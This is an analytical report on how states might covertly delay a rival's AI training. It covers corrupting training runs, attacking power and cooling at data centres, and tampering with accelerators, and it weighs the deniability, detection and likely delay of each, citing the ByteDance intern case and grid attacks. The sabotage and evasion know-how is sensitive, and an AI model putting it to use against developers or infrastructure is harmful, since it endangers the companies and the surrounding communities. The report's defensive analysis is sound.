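Ma and colleagues concluded that the most reliable defence was to do some of the work twice and compare the results. Developers have since found ways to do this with less extra computation. The ByteDance detector uses calculations that training repeats anyway, and rechecks suspicious ones when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It slowed training by 0.86%, which is less than a day in a 100-day run. It missed at least one faulty GPU, whose errors fell outside the calculations it covered.

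The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler check by another developer. Several groups of GPUs hold copies of the same model, which should be identical. The software periodically computes a short fingerprint of each copy, and a mismatch means something has gone wrong. The developer introduced the check to catch defective GPUs, but it also exposed subtle software bugs that would otherwise have caused a slow drift.

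Smaller experiments suggest that repair can also be quick. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, introduced artificial faults into models with up to 1.3 billion weights and looked for updates that seemed harmful. Repeating only the latest training step limited the damage. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, kept the training of two models, each with about a billion weights or fewer, close to a fault-free run, but slowed it by 1.65–6.76%. At the upper end, protection would add almost a week to a 100-day run, a longer delay than many of the attacks discussed here would cause. A developer that adopted this protection for fear of sabotage would therefore suffer a small delay even if nobody attacked.

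Comparing machines can reveal one that disagrees with the rest, but not a mistake in the software they all share. Fast16 exploited a similar weakness when it spread to neighbouring computers. A developer has to rely on reviewing changes to its code and knowing what a healthy run should look like to catch altered software. ByteDance's system automatically returns to an older version of the code when replacing machines and restarting don't help. This rule is intended for honest mistakes but would work equally well against recent tampering.

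### Does unpredictable training give cover?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that a saboteur could go undetected. They write that training runs are non-deterministic, meaning that two identical attempts give different results, and that the outcome is hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. A disappointing model would therefore not prove that anyone had sabotaged the run.

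Developers can now largely avoid non-determinism in training, which arises mainly because thousands of processors add numbers in varying order and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. Zheng and colleagues describe how ByteDance fixes the order of operations and records the random choices, so that a healthy cluster repeats a stretch of training exactly. They found that this changed training speed by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. Engineers who distrust a stretch of training can rerun it from a checkpoint, and any difference indicates a fault. According to Zheng and colleagues, several developers' technical reports suggest that this is becoming standard practice for large models.

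The second half of the claim, that outcomes are hard to predict, is partly right. Developers train small models first and use them to forecast the large model's loss. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compared loss throughout training, not just at the end. After a simple rescaling, the loss curves of small and large models matched to within the difference between two runs of the same model with different random starts. Even slightly poor settings visibly spoiled the match. Some of the networks tested were fairly modest, including one trained on chess games, but *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found the same pattern in a family of language models. In that study, departures from the common curve gave early warning of numerical faults in large training runs and helped to locate them.

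Such a forecast requires preparation, because the curves coincide only if the developer trains all its models by a consistent recipe. The earlier Llama 2 family did not meet this condition. A team that tries a new design at full scale has no such curve to compare with. New hardware can also make sabotage harder to notice. Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how the company began training on AMD chips alongside its Nvidia ones. The new chips brought new kinds of failure, including silent corruption, before the failure rate fell to less than half its peak, and an intruder's faults would have been less conspicuous during those early months. Once the problems were under control, Meta had dozens of models trained on both kinds of chip, with losses within 0.3% of each other. A second supplier's hardware is therefore a useful independent check.

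The loss is also an average, so it can be normal even if the model is bad at some things. Ma and colleagues found that the loss could look normal while the weights drifted. Tests of the checkpoints would show a general weakness, or a weakness in something the developer thought to test. Narrow or slight damage is the hardest to detect, but it does little to hold back a rival's overall progress.

An intruder who wants a long delay therefore needs damage that is large enough to matter and goes unnoticed for a long time, because once the engineers notice it, they can return to a checkpoint from before it began. Suppose corruption starts on day 40 of a run, the engineers notice on day 50, and they need three days to find the cause and clean the cluster. They lose 13 days. If they notice only on day 100, they lose more than 60. They may also struggle to tell which checkpoints are sound, because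 errors can begin well before they appear in the loss, and a cautious team would go back further than necessary. The length of the delay depends almost entirely on how soon the engineers discover the damage, and the checks of the past two years mostly serve to speed up that discovery.

### The ByteDance intern

In one public case of alleged sabotage inside a company's training systems, the suspect was an employee. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who, in its words, "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). The company denied rumours on Chinese social media that the damage involved millions of dollars and thousands of GPUs, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*.

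In November ByteDance sued the former intern, a doctoral student named Tian Keyu, in Beijing's Haidian District Court. TechNode (2024) gives the fullest account of the allegations. ByteDance says that he tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources, and that it dismissed him in August. It says he disrupted a research project in its commercial technology team but did not affect its official projects or other business. It asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. No ruling appears to be public, so these remain one side's allegations.

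If ByteDance's account is accurate, the interference lasted up to two months, as long as many frontier training runs. But the alleged culprit had legitimate access and inside knowledge of the project, both of which a foreign service would first have to acquire. He also seems to have been a gifted researcher, so screening staff for competence would probably not have excluded him. Xu (2024) reported in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award* that a paper he co-wrote won an award that December at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

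The sum ByteDance claimed in its lawsuit is a rough guide to the damage, because the company had reason to give a high figure in court and to play the damage down in public. The sum is about 0.3% of the $400 million that Mahmood cites for a single large run in 2024. The case shows that interference with a research project can continue for weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about a frontier run, where many more people watch the results and every lost hour is expensive.

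### How each form does on the three tests

Repeated interruption is fairly deniable on a small scale, because every cluster has hundreds of accidental failures and operators often restart without finding the cause. Operators usually detect each failure within seconds or minutes, and an unusual number would stand out in the records even if no single one looked deliberate. Repeated interruption is also a poor way to delay a run. Doubling the faults in Llama 3's training would have delayed it by four or five days, and recovery is faster now. The largest clusters have less room for extra failures, but an intruder would have to cause dozens a day to exploit that. Destroying the checkpoints could set a run back by weeks or months, but it would obviously trigger an immediate investigation.

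Quiet degradation is the more deniable of the two, since engineers who see strange results tend to suspect their own code first. A developer that can replay its training exactly, compares copies of the model and forecasts its loss has a good chance of finding corruption within hours or days, while one without these checks might search for weeks. Tampering with shared software is harder to find than a defective chip. A slowdown within the normal variation could set a run back by a day or two, while serious damage that went unnoticed until the end could waste most of the run. Damage on that scale requires a careless victim as well as a skilled intruder, and the developers with the most advanced models have the strongest commercial reasons to be careful with a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

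## Could an attack on power or cooling halt training?

A training run stops when its site loses electricity or cooling, however well the developer guards its software. The attacker wouldn't need to understand how the developer trains its models, and might not have to enter the developer's network, because the electricity usually comes from outside the site. A temporary outage delays the run by hours, but wrecking a large transformer, which lowers the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use, could delay it by months.

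### Power, heat and backup

The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Its computers can draw 1,037 megawatts (MW), while the whole city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates such figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, list eleven large sites from an earlier edition of the same data. The two researchers, from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, include one Chinese site, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, with 474 MW. The three largest have grown a great deal since then:

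| Site | Clancy and Naugle, June 2026 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 751 MW | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 279 MW | 946 MW |
| Abilene, Texas | 295 MW | 824 MW |

The older figures apparently include cooling and other overheads, because Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives only 206 MW for the computers at Abilene when the site had the same number of chips. Growth was therefore faster than the table suggests.

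Almost all of this electricity turns into heat. Clancy and Naugle put the load of a training rack at 100 kilowatts or more, roughly as much as fifty electric heaters in a space the size of a wardrobe. They write that racks above that level require liquid cooling. Pumps carry the liquid past the chips, and equipment outside releases the heat. The pumps also need electricity, so a power failure soon stops the cooling unless something else keeps them running.

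Batteries usually supply power for the first seconds or minutes of an outage, until generators start. At Abilene, which draws on the Texas grid, Oracle (2025) planned to use gas turbines as backup instead of the usual diesel generators. Such equipment can keep a site running through a blackout only if it can carry the full load. A developer might decide that an occasional interruption costs less than backup for every accelerator.

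Backup equipment can also cause the failure. At Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US research centre, a blown part in one battery unit stopped all three sets of chillers and water pumps. Staff shut down computers to limit the heat, bypassed the faulty unit, and restarted the cooling and then the machines. According to Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures*, spare chillers give little protection if the fault lies in controls, pipes or power supplies that they all share, and the density of AI equipment leaves operators less time to react.

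If cooling fails, accelerators slow down and then switch themselves off before the heat ruins them. Operators may shut them down sooner. During a cooling fault in November 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave powered down some of its computers to reduce the heat, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026). Shutting down interrupts training but protects the chips. The developer can then resume from a checkpoint if it saved one in permanent storage. Copies in the memory of neighbouring machines, which help when a single machine fails, disappear if the whole site loses power.

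### An outage of hours

Accidents show roughly how long recovery takes. In November 2025, staff at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, did not follow the standard procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system overloaded and the temperature rose. CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest financial markets from the building, had to suspend trading for more than ten hours (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). A power and cooling failure in the Netherlands disrupted part of Google's cloud for 14 hours and 55 minutes (ServerNews, *Зона недоступности*, 2026). The accident most relevant to a training run happened at Abilene, where winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*).

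Suppose a 90-day run loses its cooling for ten hours, as CME did. The developer saves a checkpoint to permanent storage every hour, so it loses half an hour of work on average. Engineers then have to restart thousands of machines and replace any that fail to restart. If this takes 13 hours, the run ends about a day late, on day 91. An attacker would have to cause about sixty such outages to delay the run by two months.

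Moving the run to a second site would hardly shorten the halt. A checkpoint of a model with two trillion weights might take up 32 terabytes, at 16 bytes per weight, and a link of 100 gigabits per second could copy it in about 43 minutes. But engineers would also have to clear other work off the second cluster and adapt the run to its hardware, and by then the first site would probably be working again. Similarly, CME had a backup site near New York but stayed put because, according to an unnamed source in Insurance Journal (2025), it expected the failure to be short.

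### Damage that lasts for months

Now suppose that on day 45 something destroys equipment that takes six months to replace. A developer with no other site finishes on day 270 instead of day 90. If it can move to an equally fast site within a week, it finishes on day 97. If the second site is only half as fast, the remaining 45 days of training take 90, and the run ends on day 142.

| Day on which a 90-day run ends | No second site | Equally fast second site | Second site at half speed |
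|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour outage | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Six months of repairs from day 45 | 270 | 97 | 142 |

In general, moving delays a run by

*m* + *R*(1/*f* − 1)

days, where *m* is the time the move takes, *R* is the training time left at the original speed, and *f* is the second site's speed as a fraction of the first's. Even at a quarter of the speed, the delay in this example would be 142 days, which is still shorter than the six months of repairs.

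The damage may also affect only part of a site. Abilene has eight buildings of equal capacity. If one failed halfway through a 90-day run that used all eight, the other seven could finish the remaining 45 days of work in a little over 51 days. The run would be delayed by about six days, plus the time needed to restart it. To stop the whole run for months, an attacker would have to damage something the buildings share.

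Few developers can keep an equally large site idle. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, and a complete spare would presumably cost about as much. The four largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking, down to Microsoft's 636 MW site in Atlanta, have four different owners, so a developer's second-best site may be much smaller than its best. Even a suitable second site is probably busy serving customers or running experiments. Moving the run there would save the model but displace this work, which may include research for the next model.

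Because the sites are growing so quickly, losing one disrupts training for less time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A company that loses a transformer may therefore have another on order for a site under construction, which it could use as a replacement. This would delay the new site, but the current run would wait weeks instead of months.

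### What states have done to power systems

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. Engineers restored service within about six hours by going to the substations and switching the power back on by hand. A year later, an attack on a substation near Kyiv blacked out part of the capital for about an hour. The attackers apparently also hoped to cause lasting damage to equipment, but failed. Ukraine blamed Russia, and in October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of attacks that included both blackouts. On the assumptions used above, either blackout would have set back a training run without any backup by less than a day.

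Chinese operations in the United States have so far caused no blackout. US agencies link a hacking group known in the West as Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). The FBI identified about 200 organisations the group had breached. The hackers spent ten months inside the systems of an electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. US officials believe the purpose of this access is to disrupt essential services in a conflict over Taiwan. Beijing denies any involvement.

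Such intrusions would ease the timing problem that Stuxnet illustrates, because hackers who are already inside the local utility have done much of the preparation. But the state would be using access it has kept for a war to delay training by perhaps a day, and it could lose the same access elsewhere when the attack is investigated.

In the most recent case, on 29 December 2025, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland during freezing weather, along with a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. Security software blocked the attack on the heat and power plant. SecurityWeek reports that the hackers permanently damaged some control devices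 but caused no power outage.

A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. But CERT Polska calculated that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have made the Polish grid unstable. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the minister was thinking mainly of the heat and power plant.

The same day, hackers also attacked a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. They stopped its steam turbine and water treatment system, but staff responded quickly enough to keep the heat on, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* adds that the hackers had spent 11 days studying the plant's systems and that staff began restoring the systems about two hours after the attack. The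 staff thought a contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska investigated only because the failure coincided with the other attacks, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

Officials attributed the main attacks sooner, but with less agreement. In January 2026, Polish officials linked them to the FSB, Russia's security service, while other analysts pointed to military intelligence (ThePrint). In July, the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed the FSB's Centre 16 and imposed sanctions on Russian hackers (The Record). CERT Polska has not said who attacked the smaller plant. Its head, Marcin Dudek, told the Kyiv Independent that the group behind the main attacks had done "a lot of espionage in the past but not destruction". That shift from espionage to destruction is a reason to take quiet intrusions such as Volt Typhoon's seriously, even if they have not yet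 caused damage.

In these cases, hackers never put a large transformer, turbine or cooling plant out of action for months. Stuxnet shows that malware can destroy machinery, but its makers needed years of work to target one particular design.

### The Gladstone report

The strongest public claim that an attack could put a data centre out of action for months comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, its founders, Harris and Harris (2025), interviewed more than 100 specialists, almost all anonymously, and visited a working AI data centre with former special forces soldiers and intelligence officers. One of the soldiers said a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the site. The site's head of security thought it would then take a year to reopen, or "Six months at least". Harris and Harris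 conclude that an attack costing $20,000–30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than half a year.

The public version omits the component and the method, so outsiders cannot check the cost or the repair time. The repair estimate is more credible than the cost estimate because it came from somebody who knew the building, but it is still one person's spoken answer. The word "strike" and the surrounding discussion suggest a physical attack, so we can infer little from the estimate about what hackers could do. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, adds that Harris and Harris heard of a real attack on a component of a similar site, which would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded. This account also rests on unnamed sources.

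Long waits for spare parts make the estimate plausible. Harris and Harris say that many critical components are on back order for several years and that gas turbines are sold out, though they expect that emergency powers could shorten the wait considerably. China makes many of the parts, including some that no other country produces. Harris and Harris predict that delivery times for Chinese transformers and generators will "lengthen mysteriously" as China keeps more of them for its own data centres. Unlike a cyberattack, a late delivery leaves no malware behind, and the supplier could plausibly blame a backlog of orders. A late delivery wouldn't stop a run by itself, but it could make a short repair take much longer.

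Their evidence that Chinese equipment already contains means of sabotage is weaker. They write that most transformer substations have Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors, and that such devices "are known to have been installed" in Chinese transformers. The only support they link to is a news story by CBN, an American Christian broadcaster. Popular Information's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* repeats the warning in connection with the Colossus site in Tennessee, but it is not an independent source for the claim. An article from Carnegie Mellon University argues that some components of the American grid carry more risk than others. It warns that overreacting could delay equipment the country needs, which would partly serve a saboteur's aims.

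Former counterintelligence and special operations staff also told Harris and Harris that Chinese entities secretly fund American environmental groups to hold up data centres in court. Clancy and Naugle mention that a rival could stir up existing local anger about new data centres and the power and water projects that serve them. Both methods would delay new sites rather than a current training run. They would also be hard to distinguish from the real opposition that many such projects face, and it would be just as hard to show that they caused any particular delay.

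A Chinese attack on an American site's transformers would probably gain more time than an American attack on a Chinese site's. In Clancy and Naugle's model, which maps causes but does not estimate delays, a country's AI industry grows until it runs short of some input, such as chips, electricity, water or skilled staff. An attack does most harm if it removes an input that is already scarce, which in the United States is often electricity. The American Security Project cites an estimate that 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, and calls limited power the main constraint on construction. China makes much of its own power equipment and should be able to replace it sooner.

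### How physical strikes compare

Drone strikes in the wars of 2026 have done lasting damage to data centres. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore the data and computing resources that customers had kept only at two of the sites, though most customers had resumed work in other regions. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex, whose American-designed chips Russia will struggle to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes both campaigns. Engineers reversed the disruptions from the hacks in Ukraine and Poland within hours, while Amazon's sites were still out of use after six months. However, nobody could mistake the drone strikes for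 a contractor's error, and those in the Gulf took place in an open war.

### Would it work as covert sabotage?

A single outage is quite deniable because accidents are frequent and becoming more so. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* draws on a register of such incidents. Staff at the smaller Polish plant at first blamed a contractor, and might still do so if there had been no other attacks that day. An accident would become a less plausible explanation if the same developer's runs kept losing power. Destroyed equipment would also attract far more attention than a brief failure, since the owner and its insurers would want to know why a transformer had failed before paying for a replacement.

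Everyone at the site notices an outage within seconds, but recognising it as sabotage can take months. That delay helps the attacker less than it would if the training had been corrupted, because engineers need to know the cause of an outage mainly to prevent another attack, not to resume the run.

An outage that engineers can reverse would delay training by about a day. Only lasting damage to shared equipment, at a developer with no good second site, would delay a frontier model by months. No hackers are publicly known to have done such damage to a power system, and the people who say it would be cheap to do at a data centre seem to mean a physical attack.

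An attack on the public grid would also harm people who have nothing to do with AI. A site with its own turbines might keep training while the homes and hospitals around it lost power. Some large data centres use up to five million gallons of water a day, according to the American Security Project. Most of the water systems that serve the main clusters are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives, so interfering with the supply could affect whole towns.

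Attacking only the data centre would not fully avoid this problem. The American Security Project warns that a sudden change of more than 100 MW at one site could set off failures across the grid, and Abilene's computers alone can draw eight times that. Data centres have dropped off the Texas and eastern US grids unexpectedly, which led to changes in how operators model and monitor them. A state that wanted to delay one training run could therefore black out a region by accident. It would then face a much larger investigation, and the target's government would have far stronger reasons to retaliate than if only a day's training had been lost.

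## Could tampered chips weaken a rival's cluster?

A state could also tamper with a rival's hardware at a factory or in transit, or later through an update to the software inside the chips. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone has tampered with AI accelerators to spoil training. But states have tampered with other equipment, and China has openly questioned whether it can trust American chips.

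### From design to data centre

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the accelerator market, sends its design files to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which prints the chips onto silicon wafers using machines from a handful of suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Packaging plants then join each chip to stacks of fast memory, and other companies build the packaged accelerators into servers. Manufacturers can change how an accelerator behaves even after delivery by updating its firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions.

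Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, has moved most of these stages into China:

| Stage | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States, with some teams abroad | China |
| Fabrication | Mostly Taiwan, some in Arizona | China, plus older stock from Taiwan |
| Fast memory | Mostly South Korea | South Korean stock, increasingly China |
| Packaging and server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere | China |
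| Firmware | United States, with Taiwanese parts in many servers | China |

The United States is therefore in the best position to tamper with a rival's accelerators, as long as the rival buys them from Nvidia. It would need the company's secret cooperation or agents inside it. China has no such access to the accelerators in an American cluster, but its factories make many of the parts around them, including circuit boards, cables and optical links. American agencies would find Huawei's chips much harder to tamper with, although the factories that make them still rely on foreign machines and sometimes foreign technicians.

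Congress may soon reduce the American advantage. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a bill due to be added to the annual defence bill would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Smugglers would still bring in some chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. These computers pass through middlemen, and a buyer who suspects tampering can hardly send one back to Nvidia for examination.

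### Early failure, wrong arithmetic and remote shutdown

Tampering could make accelerators fail early. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators, and 1,000 of them fail during a 100-day run because somebody weakened a component. That adds ten failures a day to the 80 that Meta's engineers expect at this size. If each added failure stalls training for three minutes, as in Meta's improved system, the run loses 50 hours, or about two days.

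A serious delay would require far more failures. If 30,000 accelerators failed halfway through and the developer had no replacements, the remaining 50 days of work would take 71, finishing the run three weeks late. But 30,000 accelerators fill 3,750 servers at eight to a server, too many to open and reseal discreetly in a warehouse, so the saboteur would have to work at a factory. The manufacturer would also receive thousands of broken units under warranty and would look for a common cause.

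Iran may have suffered an attack of this kind. Its nuclear chief said in 2007 that somebody had manipulated imported power supplies and that their failure had destroyed about 50 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran then began checking imported equipment before using it. Nobody has independently confirmed his account.

Tampered chips could also make arithmetic errors without reporting them, as naturally defective chips do in silent data corruption. Comparing results across machines can expose a few bad chips, but not a change to the design itself, because every chip would give the same wrong answer.

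An accidental flaw in Intel's Pentium processor shows how tampering might be discovered. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, found that the chip got certain divisions wrong. The flaw was in the design, so every early Pentium had it, but it affected only about one random division in nine billion. Nicely confirmed it by repeating his calculation on an older processor. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. A saboteur who altered a popular accelerator would risk discovery if any of its thousands of customers ran a similar comparison. AI developers that use hardware from two suppliers, such as Meta, routinely make such comparisons.

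Remote shutdown would do the most immediate damage. A hidden function in the chips or their firmware, often called a kill switch, could stop a whole cluster on command. But the command would have to reach the chips, and a developer can keep its training cluster off the public internet. The operators would also notice the shutdown within seconds. They might remove a switch in the firmware by installing a clean version. If the switch was in the silicon, they would have to replace the chips or find a way to block the command, and a developer without another supplier could lose months. The saboteur could probably use such a switch only once, since no foreign buyer would trust the manufacturer afterwards.

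NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the NSA promoted in 1993. Security researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is sound here because American developers train on the same chips, and a foreign service that discovered an American kill switch could use it against the United States.

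### What a buyer can check

Most large buyers begin with acceptance testing. They run new machines at full load for hours or days, compare the results with known answers and reject any machine that fails. This removes many weak parts, but it shows only how the hardware behaves during the test, so a component that will fail in six months may pass. Even accidental defects often get through, as they did at ByteDance.

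Firmware attestation checks the software inside the chip. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. The buyer compares the fingerprint with the manufacturer's published list. A match is good evidence that nobody altered the firmware after it left the manufacturer. It doesn't show that the manufacturer's own version is free of malicious code, and it provides little evidence about whether the silicon was tampered with.

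The SolarWinds case shows how serious that gap can be. In 2020, Russian hackers inserted malicious code into an official update of SolarWinds' network-management software. The update carried a valid signature, and about 18,000 customers installed it before a security company discovered the intrusion. The hackers exploited only a small fraction of those customers.

For the hardware itself, a buyer can inspect a sample, by X-raying circuit boards or cutting chips open and examining them layer by layer. If a fraction *p* of the units has been altered and the inspectors always recognise an altered one, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* units is

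1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the units are altered, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If ten units in 100,000 are altered, the chance falls to 3%. Cutting up 300 accelerators worth $30,000 each would cost $9 million, which is affordable on a $3 billion order. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against tampering widespread enough to delay a run by weeks. It is a poor defence against a few altered machines, which could spy on the developer but would hardly slow it down.

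The formula's assumption about the inspectors is optimistic, because they need to know what an untampered unit looks like. If someone altered the design before fabrication, every unit has the same alteration and the buyer has no clean one to compare them with. Only the manufacturer has the design files, and a buyer who suspects the manufacturer gains little from asking for them.

### Tampering on record

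The best-documented case of a state altering computer equipment on its way to a customer comes from the files Edward Snowden took from the NSA. A document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location, installed devices that would contact the agency, and sent the shipments on to customers. Photographs show staff opening a carton from the American manufacturer Cisco. One device first made contact several months later.

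The NSA used these implants for espionage, but a saboteur could use the same access. The agency chose individual shipments for particular targets, which made the method precise but small in scale. American authorities have apparently since used similar access to AI hardware. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, in at least one case inside the servers themselves.

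Israel has shown that tampering can also work on thousands of devices. In September 2024, pagers and radios in which it had hidden explosives blew up across Lebanon, killing dozens of people and injuring thousands. Most of the victims were members of Hezbollah, the militant group that had bought the devices, but children were among the dead. Israel had set up front companies and prepared for years. It could reach so many targets because one organisation had ordered a particular batch for its members.

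The most famous allegation of tampering with server hardware remains unproven. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military agents had added tiny chips to circuit boards made for Supermicro, a Californian server company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon issued detailed denials, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's. An investigation firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its account and published a longer one in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board, which would be surprising if there were many.

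### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful accelerator, for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. About two weeks later, according to CTV News, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

According to TRT World, the regulator said it summoned Nvidia because American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "mature". Neither reason shows that the H20 contained such technology, and the regulator does not appear to have published any technical evidence since. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty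 under Chinese law.

Nvidia denied the charge the same day. The following week it published a longer denial, in English and Chinese, that also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for hardware controls (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). The denial is plausible, since a secret switch could ruin the company, but no manufacturer can prove that its chips lack a hidden function. Beijing wants Chinese developers to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to raise the alarm whether or not it believed the charge.

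Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20. But by January 2026, China had allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Either the authorities never took the danger of a kill switch very seriously, or they decided their developers needed the computing power enough to accept the risk.

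### Location checks on exported chips

The proposals the Chinese regulator mentioned are now close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Faisal reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

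A version of the Chip Security Act at the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The mechanism does not have to be inside the chip. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would satisfy the version a House committee passed in March, and objects that smugglers could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

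The chip could also answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer returns within five milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. Network congestion can make a chip seem farther than it is, but never nearer.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately that the company could do the tracking, though he has nothing in writing.

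Nvidia has since partly confirmed this. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds outside the United States (newer companies that rent out AI computing) must install its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from operating data and signal delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date. It also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that such checks are accurate to within about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country.

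A location check cannot stop a chip from working. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, also says that checks by signal would not enable government surveillance. But Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. Whoever issued the licences could then halt a foreign cluster by withholding one. This would be open policy, not covert sabotage, though an intruder in the licensing system might be able to do the same in secret. The licensing requirement would also give Beijing a much better argument than it had in 2025.

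### What suspicion can do by itself

A state may be able to delay a rival without altering any hardware. If a developer hears that its new accelerators may be compromised and spends a week retesting them before a run, it loses more time than it would have lost to the 1,000 weakened chips in the earlier example. If it rejects them and trains on chips 80% as fast, a 100-day run takes 125 days. Iran's engineers lost time in a similar way after Stuxnet came to light.

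The United States has acted on suspicion too. Congress has provided almost $5 billion to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in the networks of small American telephone companies, although officials have never published evidence that either Chinese company used its equipment to sabotage a network.

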